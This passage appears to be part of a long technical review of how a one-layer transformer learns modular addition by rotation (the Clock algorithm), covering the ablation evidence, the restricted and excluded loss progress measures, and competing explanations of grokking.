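How much a behavioral test reveals also depends on which outputs the tester records. The modular-addition network chooses 12,769 answers, one for each pair of inputs. It produces about 1.44 million logits, because it scores all 113 possible answers for every pair. Two networks can choose the same answers but produce very different scores.

These scores, called logits, contain clues to the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues broke the logits down into waves in a and b and found that only twenty components, built from five frequencies, had an appreciable size. Anyone with the full scores could have found this pattern without seeing the weights. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) could distinguish two algorithms for modular addition by whether the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. Logits are outputs, so this is behavioral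 evidence, but a user who sees only the final answer does not have it.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that one can often recover a ReLU network's architecture and weights from its outputs alone. The output of such a network changes at a constant rate as the input varies, until some neuron switches between zero and a positive value and the rate changes. By trying many inputs, an algorithm can locate these boundaries, work out which neuron produces each one, and reconstruct the weights. Some ambiguity always remains, since reordering the neurons in a layer does not change the outputs. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) studies more generally when a network's outputs on all possible inputs determine its weights, apart from such trivial changes.

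These results show that a network's weights can sometimes be learned from its inputs and outputs, which was long assumed to be impossible, but they do little to weaken the case for mechanistic analysis. The recovery method relies on varying the input continuously, and the modular-addition network accepts only discrete symbols, so it cannot be given a value between 59 and 60. Even with all the weights, a researcher would still have to work out the algorithm they implement.

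### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Evidence from inside a network can also fit more than one explanation of how it works. When He and colleagues recorded only three units of four-unit networks, they got identical data from networks that differed almost as much as possible in how strongly their units worked together.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor a man. Suppose that every doctor in its training text was a man and every man was a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron that makes the translation masculine. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would not. Researchers cannot tell which from the training text, even with full access to the neuron. They need sentences about women who are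 doctors or men who are not.

Lee and colleagues think interpretability could nevertheless become a way to evaluate models, alongside benchmarks, if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if an experiment could prove it wrong, and engineers could then rely on it when repairing a known fault. It is reproducible if repeated analyses and slightly different inputs lead to the same mechanism, so that researchers can use it to detect bad reasoning behind an acceptable answer. It is predictive if analysts can use it to anticipate errors that nobody has noticed yet. For example, an analyst who finds that a model's representations of gender and profession are entangled should be able to predict which sentences it will mistranslate and write a test for them.

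Some interpretability researchers say their current methods fall short. Much of their criticism concerns sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, ideally with one concept per direction. Changing one direction often affects several behaviors at once, and the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several directions can also seem to control the same behavior. In one case they cite, researchers found a direction for refusing requests in chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

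Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three demands: sparse autoencoders, probes, attention patterns, and models that must reason through a list of human concepts. No family meets all three demands, and attention patterns meet none. The ratings are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, and they have no separate entry for the complete reverse engineering of a small network. They still suggest that the case for using interpretation as evaluation depends on methods better than these four.

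Careless statistics can weaken internal evidence further. Researchers often use a batch of prompts to estimate how well a few attention heads carry some piece of information, then treat the estimate as conclusive. He and colleagues tested this procedure on claims that were false by half a percentage point. It accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their own procedure accepted no false claims in 3,600 trials.

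### The advantages of behavioral tests

Testing a network's behavior usually takes much less work than examining its internals. A tester only has to run the model and compare its outputs with reference answers. This works for a model of any size, even if its developer keeps the weights secret. By contrast, He and colleagues needed between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions to show that no pair of attention heads was enough to carry the answer in a given language model and task.

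Behavioral tests also measure what users encounter. Someone who relies on a translation cares whether it is correct, and a test on typical sentences estimates how often it will be wrong, whatever the cause. A mechanistic analysis may find one pathway that contributes to a behavior and miss others, and Barez and colleagues warn that even a well-tested account of a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behavior. They consider behavioral tests essential for quick checks during development and for deciding what deserves closer study. Such tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, because the right prompt might still reveal it.

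Williams and colleagues observe that the search for a mechanism usually begins with behavior, because researchers first need to describe what they want to explain. Power and colleagues discovered grokking by measuring accuracy and loss, without analyzing a circuit. Those measurements gave Nanda and Lieberum a reason to look for the algorithm in the weights.

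## The algorithm Nanda and Lieberum found in a network that adds

Tom Lieberum did the early work on the modular-addition network, reproducing grokking on modular subtraction and finding that a one-layer transformer was enough to show it. The transformer did not need LayerNorm, a common step that rescales activations and makes them harder to analyze. Lieberum also noticed that the network's weights and activations were strongly periodic, rising and falling in regular waves as the input numbers increased. Neel Nanda led the rest of the project and worked out what the waves were for.

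Nanda had left the AI company Anthropic a few months earlier. In *Interlude*, a short note on his personal blog, he introduced the analysis as a first set of interesting results from his independent research. In their August 2022 post, Nanda and Lieberum discuss what the work might mean for AI safety, but Nanda admits there that he came up with this reasoning afterwards. He actually did the work because he was on holiday and got "extremely nerd-sniped", meaning that he could not leave the puzzle alone. He had not predicted the algorithm and did nothing to encourage the network to learn it.

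Three more researchers joined Nanda and Lieberum for the 2023 paper. Lawrence Chan did much of the writing and examined how far the results held for other small transformers, and Jess Smith ran experiments with other random starting weights and network designs. Jacob Steinhardt suggested framing the work as a search for progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in performance and are causally tied to it. The paper's two main measures, restricted loss and excluded loss, come from applying the ablations described below to networks still in training. But Nanda studied the finished network first. He told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he had tried hard to understand the network at the end of training, and that what happened during training then "just fell out".

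The network is the one-layer transformer described earlier, with vectors of 128 numbers, four attention heads that each work with 32 numbers, and 512 neurons in the MLP. Nanda and colleagues trained it for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Training was full-batch, meaning every step used all of the roughly 3,830 training pairs, so one epoch was one step. They used AdamW, a standard training procedure that adapts the size of each weight's adjustments and applies weight decay separately. They set the weight decay to 1 and the learning rate to 0.001, which together shrink the weights by 0.1% per step.

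### Addition as rotation

Adding five hours on a clock turns the hour hand by five twelfths of a circle, and a full turn returns it to where it started. The network adds in a similar way, but with 113 positions on the circle instead of 12 and with several hands that turn at different speeds. Increasing a number by 1 turns the hand with frequency k by the angle w = 2πk/113, or k/113 of a full circle, so the number a corresponds to the angle wa. The cosine and sine of that angle are the coordinates of the hand's tip.

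The algorithm starts by looking up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Training can store these values in the embedding table, so the network doesn't have to compute them with weighted sums and cut-offs.

The network then has to find the angle of the sum. Two identities from school trigonometry give its cosine and sine:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

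This is the difficult step for a network because it has to compute the products. The same step also gives the remainder after division by 113. If a + b is 113 or more, the hand has reached or passed its starting point and points to the remainder, so the network doesn't need to subtract 113 separately.

Next, the network compares this angle with the angle of every possible answer c. A third identity gives the score:

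cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For a given c, the values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed, so the weights can store them and the score is an ordinary weighted sum. The score cos(w(a + b − c)) reaches its maximum of 1 only when c has the same angle as a + b. Among the numbers from 0 to 112, only the correct answer does.

Finally, the network adds up the scores from several frequencies, each with its own positive coefficient α:

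logit of c ≈ α₁cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + α₂cos(w₂(a + b − c)) + …

Nanda and his co-authors called this procedure Fourier multiplication. Zhong and colleagues later named it the Clock algorithm.

### Why the network uses several frequencies

A small case shows the effect of adding frequencies. Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the correct answer is 1. At frequency 1, w is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The lookup gives cos(3w) = −0.90, sin(3w) = 0.43, cos(5w) = −0.22 and sin(5w) = −0.97. The identities then give

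cos(8w) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62

sin(8w) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78

These are the coordinates of a hand at 51.4 degrees, the position of the number 1. With p = 7 there are only three frequencies, and they score the seven possible answers as follows.

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum of 1 and 2 | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
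| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores highest, but the next-highest answers, 0 and 2, score 0.62. Adding frequency 2, which gives 0 and 2 a negative score, raises the correct answer to 2.00 and lowers those two to 0.40. With all three frequencies, the correct answer scores 3.00 and every wrong answer scores −0.50, because the waves all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

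With p = 113, a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from its closest rivals. At frequency 1, the correct answer's neighbors score about 0.9985, only about 0.0015 less than the answer itself. No other frequency does better alone, because 113 is prime and so each frequency gives the possible answers the same set of scores in a different order. At frequency 14, for example, the closest rivals are the numbers 8 away from the correct answer, since 8 × 14 = 112 is one short of 113. Nanda and colleagues point out that these numbers score −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the scores from the two frequencies rules them out. Numbers 16 away from the answer still score 0.994 and 0.961 at these two frequencies, but a third frequency, 52, gives them a negative score.

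The network uses five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If each had a coefficient of 1, the correct answer's logit would be 5.00 and the next highest about 2.59. The loss depends on the differences between logits. Reaching the network's loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ would take a coefficient of around 10,000 with one frequency, but only about 7 for each of five equally weighted frequencies. Large coefficients require large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

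### Finding the steps in the weights

The periodic patterns Lieberum had noticed suggested using a Fourier transform, and Nanda applied it to one component after another. He found only a few frequencies in the embedding, which was the first strong evidence about the algorithm.

This evidence also explained the circle that Liu and colleagues had seen when they plotted the embedding of a similar network. If the embedding stores cos(wa) and sin(wa), plotting one against the other puts the 113 numbers on a circle. The standard way of choosing two dimensions to plot doesn't always show the circle, because it can pick out waves of two different frequencies, as it did in Nanda's network.

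A periodic embedding is still compatible with many ways of adding, so the researchers also had to find where the multiplication takes place. Some of it happens in the attention heads. The equals sign gives only 0.1 to 0.4% of its attention to itself, so each head in effect divides its attention between a and b. Nanda and colleagues found that the share A that goes to a follows a simple formula with a single frequency for each head:

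A ≈ 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

Here α and β are constants that differ between heads. The formula accounts for 97.9% to 99.1% of the variance in A, where 100% would be an exact fit. A head multiplies information from a by A and information from b by 1 − A. If that information contains waves of the same frequency, the result includes products such as cos(wa)cos(wb).

Two heads form products in this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The attention of the other two varies at frequency 42, but with opposite signs. When one attends more to a, the other attends less, so the periodic parts of their attention cancel out. Together, they only make the waves of all five key frequencies larger. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay kept the embedding small and that the network compensated by using two heads as amplifiers.

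The MLP's neurons form more products. Nanda and colleagues fitted a formula to each neuron's output, using waves of a single key frequency in a and b and products of those waves. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the formula accounted for more than 85% of the variance. These neurons fall into five groups, one for each key frequency. The group for frequency 14 has 44 neurons.

The first neuron in the network belongs to the group for frequency 42. In the formula Nanda and Lieberum give for it, the products of a wave in a and a wave in b are

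36(cos(wa)sin(wb) + sin(wa)cos(wb)) − 10cos(wa)cos(wb) + 38sin(wa)sin(wb)

The identities turn this expression into

36sin(w(a + b)) − 24cos(w(a + b)) + 14cos(w(a − b))

The neuron therefore carries information about the sum, but also about the difference a − b, which is useless for addition. Its full formula also contains waves in a alone and in b alone. No single neuron of this kind computes the angle of the sum, so the useful terms have to add up across a group of neurons while the other terms cancel.

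The weights that turn neurons into logits make this happen. They form a table with 113 rows, one for each possible answer, and 512 columns, one for each neuron. Nanda and colleagues showed that ten patterns, cos(wc) and sin(wc) at each of the five key frequencies, reproduce this table with an error of less than 0.55% of its overall size. Each pattern is paired with a particular weighted sum of the neurons. If the network uses this algorithm, the sum paired with cos(wc) should be a multiple of cos(w(a + b)), and the sum paired with sin(wc) should be a multiple of sin(w(a + b)).

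The measured sums fit this prediction closely. At frequency 42, the one that goes with cos(wc) is approximately

64.6cos(wa)cos(wb) − 68.5sin(wa)sin(wb)

An exact multiple of cos(w(a + b)) would have two coefficients of the same size and opposite sign, but the sizes of these two differ by about 6%. In each of the ten sums, a single cosine or sine of w(a + b) accounts for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance. The waves in a alone and in b alone have almost vanished.

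Finally, Nanda and colleagues approximated the network's logits with a weighted sum of five cosines from the last step of the algorithm, fitting only the five coefficients to the data. The sum accounts for 95% of the variance in about 1.44 million logits. Five coefficients cannot store the answers for thousands of pairs, so the close fit cannot come from a lookup table.

### Removing and replacing parts

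A good fit shows that a pattern is present, but not that the network depends on it. Nanda and colleagues therefore removed parts of the network or replaced them with what the algorithm predicted, and measured the loss. A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the trained network | Loss after the change |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
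| Replace the curve that sets each head's attention with a straight line | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) parts of the neurons at the key frequencies | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten weighted sums of neurons | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten weighted sums and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
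| Replace the logits with the fitted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The MLP has 512 neurons, so its output can vary in 512 independent directions, but the algorithm uses only ten weighted sums of those neurons. Keeping only those ten directions cuts the loss by half. Removing them and keeping the other 502 makes the network worse than one that treats every answer as equally likely. Removing any single key frequency from the logits also raises the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency does no harm.

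The improvements are large in proportion but tiny in absolute terms. A single wrong answer in the full table of 12,769 pairs would raise the average loss by at least 5 × 10⁻⁵, over 200 times the loss of the unchanged network. So neither that network nor any version with a lower loss makes mistakes on the pairs tested, and the changes only make correct answers slightly more certain.

They are still informative, because if the network also needed another method to answer the held-out pairs, removing everything outside the algorithm should have made it perform worse. Instead, it performed slightly better. Some of the removed material probably came from memorization. Nanda and Lieberum found that the finished network still had a lower loss on its training pairs than on the held-out ones, and that this difference disappeared when they kept only the waves of a + b at the key frequencies.

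The tests are less informative about the inside of the MLP. Nanda and colleagues replaced neurons with formulas fitted to the neurons' own outputs. The network still worked, which shows that the formulas capture what the neurons contribute, but it doesn't show how their weights and the ReLU function produce those contributions.

### Results from other networks

Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights gave similar results. Nanda and colleagues found three or four key frequencies in each. One network used 2, 9, 19 and 31, while another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the others lowered it from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

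They also varied the value of p, the amount of training data and the number of layers, and tried other ways of discouraging memorization. They concluded that every network that generalized after training with weight decay used "some variation" of the algorithm. With p = 109, the sum of cosines accounted for 95% to 98.5% of the variance in the logits. For five networks with two layers, the range was 84% to 92%. A network trained on 80% of all pairs had only two key frequencies, and the sum of cosines accounted for 63.9% of the variance. That network still answered more than 99.95% of the held-out pairs correctly.

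The fit was also poorer in some networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. With a fifth of the neurons switched off at a time, the networks had eight or nine key frequencies, their embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies, and the sum of cosines accounted for 71% to 74% of the variance. These networks may well use the same identities, but despite their high test scores, the evidence is weaker than for the main network.

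### Why the algorithm works on unseen pairs

The algorithm explains why the network can add pairs that were not in its training data. Suppose 60 + 70 was left out. About 34 training pairs still had 60 as the first number and about 34 had it as the second, and the same is true of 70. The network could therefore learn where both numbers lie on each circle. It also uses the same weights for every pair when it combines angles and compares them with possible answers, so training on other pairs shaped those weights too.

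At frequency 14, the number 60 lies at 49/113 of a turn and 70 lies at 76/113. The two angles add up to 125/113, a full turn plus 12/113. The correct answer, 17, also lies at 12/113. The angles match at every other frequency too, because the angle-sum identities hold for all angles. None of the steps depends on whether the pair was in the training data.

The algorithm also implies that pairs with the same remainder should receive the same scores. There are 113 pairs whose remainder is 17, and about a third of them were in the training data. If the scores depend only on the remainder of a + b, a network that gets those training pairs right will also get the others right. Memorization would not produce this pattern, because each stored answer would be independent of the rest.

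The network follows the algorithm only approximately, and the five cosines don't account for 5% of the variance in its logits. The explanation works only if these deviations are too small to raise a wrong answer's logit above the right one's. Using several frequencies helps because it puts the correct answer's logit well above the others, whereas with a single frequency even a slight error in the waves could have changed the answer.

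The answers are correct because rotations combine in the same way as remainders do, and the weights carry out the rotations accurately enough.

### Details that stayed unexplained

The analysis left several gaps, although the 2022 post describes the algorithm as fully reverse engineered. The embedding contains a sixth frequency, 31, that the neurons do not use, and Nanda and Lieberum did not know why. They noticed that frequencies 25 and 31 seemed to compete between epochs 12,000 and 14,000, but did not investigate. They also found a group of neurons, with no clear purpose, that belong to none of the five frequencies and are active for every input. Such neurons only pass on weighted sums, so they cannot help with multiplication.

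The particular frequencies appeared arbitrary and changed with the random starting weights, and Nanda and Lieberum could not explain why the network settled on five or six instead of more or fewer. They also had not worked out how the network stored memorized answers before it learned to add. They analyzed the network as it was before another small, sudden change around epoch 43,000, which they could not explain.

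The most important gap was how the MLP multiplies. Nanda had expected the attention heads to form the products and was surprised that the ReLU neurons did so as well. The researchers showed that the neurons' output contained the products, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they did not explain how the MLP computes them. That paper treats the computation as numerical integration, in which many neurons together approximate an area under a curve.

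ReLU can help to multiply because its output is half its input plus half the input's absolute value, and an absolute value behaves somewhat like a square. The square of cos(wa) + cos(wb) contains the product 2cos(wa)cos(wb). In line with this, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that trained networks without attention kept working when the researchers replaced ReLU with certain other functions, but that accuracy fell almost to zero with x or x³, which have no square-like part. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that in networks of this type, ReLU neurons with suitable wave-shaped weights produce a multiple of cos(w(c − a − b)) on average.

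These gaps cast little doubt on the overall algorithm, because the ablations test the waves of a + b directly, whatever produces them. But the gaps weaken the claim to have fully reverse engineered the network. Nanda later acknowledged in a review of the post that they had not fully understood some details of even this model.

In the same review, he called the work one of the coolest pieces of research he had done, but thought people often overrated it. In his view, its main value was in showing that researchers can recover a nontrivial, unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He was much less interested in the particular algorithm and the account of grokking. He said the techniques were highly specific to modular addition and not very useful on real models, though he hoped they might prove relevant to how language models add.

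The method supports this caution. Once Nanda had recognized the waves, he could use textbook identities to predict what to look for in the later parts of the network, but a researcher studying how a language model continues a sentence has no comparable guide. Nanda warned that people underestimate how much harder real models are to interpret, even language models with only one layer. He thought there was little left to learn from small algorithmic tasks and had turned to language models in his own work.

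## How the generalizing mechanism grows during training

The modular-addition network soon fitted its training pairs, but for roughly the first 10,000 epochs it showed no outward sign of learning to add. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm the trained network used, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network and find out whether it had appeared suddenly or grown gradually before there was any outward sign of it.

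### Progress measures

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues had asked a similar question about another task. The networks had to learn which three digits of a random string mattered and report whether those three contained an odd number of 1s, as in the task that Pearce and colleagues later used. A partly correct guess does no better than chance, because the parity of a wrong set of digits is unrelated to the answer even if the set includes two of the right three. The error stayed near 50% for most of training and then fell quickly, as if training had searched at random until it found the right digits.

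Several observations were evidence against the idea that training searches at random. Some random searches succeed almost at once, but none of a million training runs did. Runs with the same starting weights took similar times to succeed, even when they trained on different examples. For some of these networks, Barak and colleagues proved that the average gradient at the start of training separates the relevant digits from the others, so training can gradually amplify a small signal. They detected this growth while the error was still flat by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

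They called such a quantity a progress measure, a number computed from the state of the network during training that predicts how long training will take to succeed. Nanda and colleagues require only that the measure change smoothly before performance changes and be causally tied to the change in performance, so it need not predict the timing. They found their measures by reverse engineering a trained network instead of analyzing the learning process mathematically.

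### Restricted and excluded loss

Training loss cannot show whether a network is memorizing, adding or doing some of both, so Nanda and colleagues separated the two solutions by removing waves from the logits.

The restricted loss is the loss calculated from only the constant term and the waves of a + b at the five key frequencies, with everything else set to zero. A low restricted loss means that the part of the network that carries out the Clock algorithm can give the right answers on its own.

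For the excluded loss, they instead removed the key frequencies, kept the rest, and measured the loss on the training pairs. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few should have little effect on them, but it should make answers computed with the Clock algorithm wrong. The excluded loss is therefore low while the network relies on memorization and rises as the network shifts to using the Clock algorithm.

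### From memorization to cleanup

Nanda and colleagues followed both measures through training and divided it into three phases.

| | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | stays low | stays low |
| Test loss | high | high | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | begins to fall | keeps falling |

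By epoch 1,400, the network could fit its training pairs without the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 epochs, its training and test losses hardly moved. But the excluded loss rose, which means its training answers depended more and more on those frequencies, and the restricted loss fell, which means the frequencies alone produced better answers. The sum of the squared weights also fell, which suggests that weight decay was driving the change, since relying less on memorized answers let the network keep its training loss low with smaller weights.

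Test accuracy jumped only in the cleanup phase, when most of the algorithm was already in place. The delay makes sense because each logit is the sum of contributions from the algorithm and the memorized solution. Both favor the right answer on training pairs, but the memorized part can favor a wrong one on held-out pairs. Suppose the algorithm gives the right answer a lead of 10 over each of the 112 wrong answers. If the memorized part adds 12 to one of them, the network gets the sum wrong. The restricted loss leaves out this interference, so it falls before the test loss does. During cleanup, weight decay removed the memorized part. The sum of the squared weights dropped sharply, and the embedding and output weights became concentrated on fewer frequencies.

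The phases overlap. The restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the algorithm was still improving as test accuracy rose.

These measurements count against Millidge's 2022 proposal that a network, after fitting its training data, wanders at random among the many weight settings that fit equally well until it reaches one that generalizes. If so, the key frequencies should have shown no steady trend before the jump, but their influence grew for about 8,000 epochs. This network also trained on every training pair at every step, so random sampling of examples could not have made it wander. Chance may still have mattered at the start, because the random initial weights affect which frequencies the network ends up using.

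### Phase changes and limited data

Nanda and Lieberum proposed in their 2022 post that grokking occurs when a phase change, an abrupt improvement during training, combines with regularization and limited data. Phase changes can happen even when data are plentiful. Regularization, such as weight decay, makes the general solution preferable to memorizing, but only slightly when data are limited.

Nanda and Lieberum tested the idea on several other tasks, including adding two five-digit numbers and continuing a repeated passage in a random sequence. When the networks received fresh examples at every step, their loss fell abruptly, and they performed equally well on training and test data. With limited data and weight decay, the networks grokked. For five-digit addition, Nanda and Lieberum searched by hand for the amount of data at which a network goes from memorizing to generalizing, and arrived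 at 700 examples. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that grokking lies between fast generalization and pure memorization.

The addition result also shows that grokking can occur when there are many possible inputs and the network trains on very few of them. There are 10 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and the network had trained on fewer than one in ten million of them.

Nanda and Lieberum suggested that the change is abrupt because a general solution has several parts that are useful only together. In the Clock algorithm, for instance, waves in the embedding help only if later layers multiply them, and the products help only if the output weights can use them. Early in training, every part is crude, so improving one barely lowers the loss. As the parts improve, each makes the others more useful, and learning accelerates. Memorizing needs less coordination, so it comes first. After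 that, weight decay favors any change that fits the training data with smaller weights. For example, a network that learns that a + b = b + a has about half as much to memorize.

They were confident in the experimental results but called this explanation speculative and warned that it could be completely wrong. They did not know how the first rough parts arise. Their best guess was that the random starting weights contain useful fragments by chance. Eric Michaud had found some evidence for this. When he viewed an untrained embedding along the directions in which the trained one forms a circle, he could already see a rough circle. They also speculated that large models learn through many small phase changes, which add up to a smooth loss curve.

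### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned the idea that weight decay prefers the general solution into a theory with testable predictions. Training with weight decay roughly minimizes

loss on the training data + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where α is the strength of the decay. Once every training answer is right, larger logits still reduce the first term, but they usually require larger weights, which increase the second. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, training should eventually strengthen the more efficient one at the expense of the other. Grokking follows if the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

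A memorizing circuit has to store something for each new example, so it should become less efficient as the training set grows, while a circuit that performs the addition should not. Varma and colleagues therefore expected a critical dataset size, below which memorizing is more efficient. They checked the reasoning on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels can only memorize, and they needed larger weights to reach the same logits when they had more examples. Networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric algorithm did not need larger weights.

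Varma and colleagues used the theory to predict an effect that they believed nobody had reported, which they called ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table and then continued training on a small part of it. If that part was below the critical size, test accuracy fell from perfect to near zero as the networks went back to memorizing. The networks saw no new examples in this second stage, so new learning could not have displaced the algorithm. As they had predicted, the critical size was the same for different strengths of weight decay, because the strength does not affect which circuit is more efficient.

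Varma and colleagues have weaker evidence for a second effect, semi-grokking. Near the critical dataset size, a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits and generalize late but only partly. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly ended this way, one with a test accuracy of 83%. The theory allows for semi-grokking but doesn't require it, and they suspected that many of these networks would have generalized fully with more training.

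Varma and colleagues' theory does not explain why the generalizing circuit takes longer to develop than the memorizing one. It also depends on weight decay, although Power and colleagues had observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that their explanation was incomplete and speculated that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to that of weight decay.

### Grokking without weight decay

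Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced much of the apparent need for weight decay to rounding errors. The loss depends on the softmax function, which turns the logits z into probabilities:

probability of answer c = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_0) + e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_112)).

Computers usually do this calculation with about seven significant digits. If the right answer's logit is more than about 17 above a rival's, adding the rival's term may leave the sum unchanged. When this happens for every rival, the computed probability is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0, so that training pair no longer strengthens the right answer. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. Nanda and colleagues had earlier attributed sudden spikes in the loss to a very similar error.

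Networks drift toward this point because, once all their training answers are right, they can lower the loss by multiplying every logit by the same factor. In the networks studied, enlarging the weights does roughly this. Scaling the logits changes no answers, so it cannot improve test accuracy. Prieto and colleagues found that, soon after the networks had fitted their training data, the weight updates pointed largely in the direction that scales the logits. They argue that this causes the delay in generalization, and that softmax collapse can then stop learning altogether.

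They tested the argument with two changes to training, neither of which used weight decay. The first replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. On 40% of the addition table, a network that had stayed at the level of guessing now grokked, even though its weights grew substantially. The second removed the part of each adjustment that only rescales the weights. If g is the gradient and θ the list of weights, the training rule uses

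g′ = g − (g·θ / θ·θ) θ.

With this rule, networks generalized without first overfitting. A transformer learning modular subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

Grokking therefore requires neither weight decay nor shrinking weights, although cleanup by weight decay still describes the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained well. Rounding errors explain why learning stalls, but not why training favors the general algorithm once learning can continue. Prieto and colleagues cite proofs that certain networks keep increasing the right answer's lead relative to the size of their weights, even without weight decay. This tendency closely resembles a preference for efficient circuits, and Varma and colleagues had cited some of the same work in their speculation about gradient descent, so the two accounts may be compatible.

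Grokking may have more than one cause, and two networks can have similar learning curves for different reasons. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a simple setting in which grokking can occur without weight decay. In that setting, the delay before generalization depends jointly on the starting weights, the strength of the signal, the regularization and the number of examples relative to the number of dimensions.

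### Who supplied the algorithm?

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, March 2026) reported signs of the algorithm in networks that could not add. Swaroop trained ReLU networks with 256 neurons and no attention on addition modulo 97, in some cases after replacing 30% of the training labels with wrong ones. The networks trained with wrong labels scored 0.40% on held-out pairs, below the roughly 1% expected from guessing.

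Swaroop then built an idealized copy of each network. Every neuron has one set of input weights for a, another for b, and a set of output weights. Swaroop found the strongest wave in each set and recorded its phase, or position along the cycle. The weights for a also supplied a single frequency for the neuron. Swaroop then replaced the learned weights with perfect waves that had these phases and that frequency. The input waves were square, as in networks that had generalized, and the output waves were cosines. All the waves had the same height. The copies scored 95.8% on average. Swaroop also copied networks with correct labels at the moment they first reached 99% training accuracy. At that stage the networks got almost no held-out pairs right, but their copies scored about 85%.

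From this, Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network has already encoded while memorizing. The procedure clearly relied on something the networks had learned, since copies made from random weights performed at chance. In neurons that work, the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases, and the networks had partly learned this relation. The procedure also failed on networks that used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. Those networks scored 99.6%, but their phases follow a slightly different relation, and their copies scored about 1%.

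But Swaroop also contributed a good deal by choosing the shape of the waves, making them all the same height and discarding everything else in the weights. When the early copies kept the learned heights and biases, their accuracy fell from 85% to 55%. At that stage, no neuron met Swaroop's standard for being clearly periodic, and only 16% had the same dominant frequency in all three sets of weights. Chance would produce such a match in about 0.04% of neurons, so the pattern was real but weak.

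Much of the information about phases came from the network, but the analyst turned it into a working algorithm. Like a successful linear probe, the result shows that the information was present, but not that the network was using it to answer. The restricted loss also requires the analyst to know the finished algorithm, but it is a more conservative test because it keeps the waves at the strength they have in the network.

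### Hindsight and prediction

Researchers can compute a new network's restricted or excluded loss only after training ends, because both require the key frequencies, which differ between runs and which researchers identify from the finished network. According to Barez and colleagues, analysts usually apply progress measures this way, first working out the completed mechanism and then applying the measure to versions of the network saved earlier in training.

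The measures track frequencies chosen because they ended up large, so those frequencies must have grown at some point. But they need not have grown gradually or started growing thousands of epochs before the jump, so the measures are still good evidence of hidden progress. Nobody could have used the measures at epoch 5,000 to predict when the jump would come, however. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general threshold for predicting it, and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

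Even in hindsight, such measures may give little warning. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to tell whether two numbers were both odd or both even. A version of the restricted loss adapted to this task stayed flat for thousands of epochs, then began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did.

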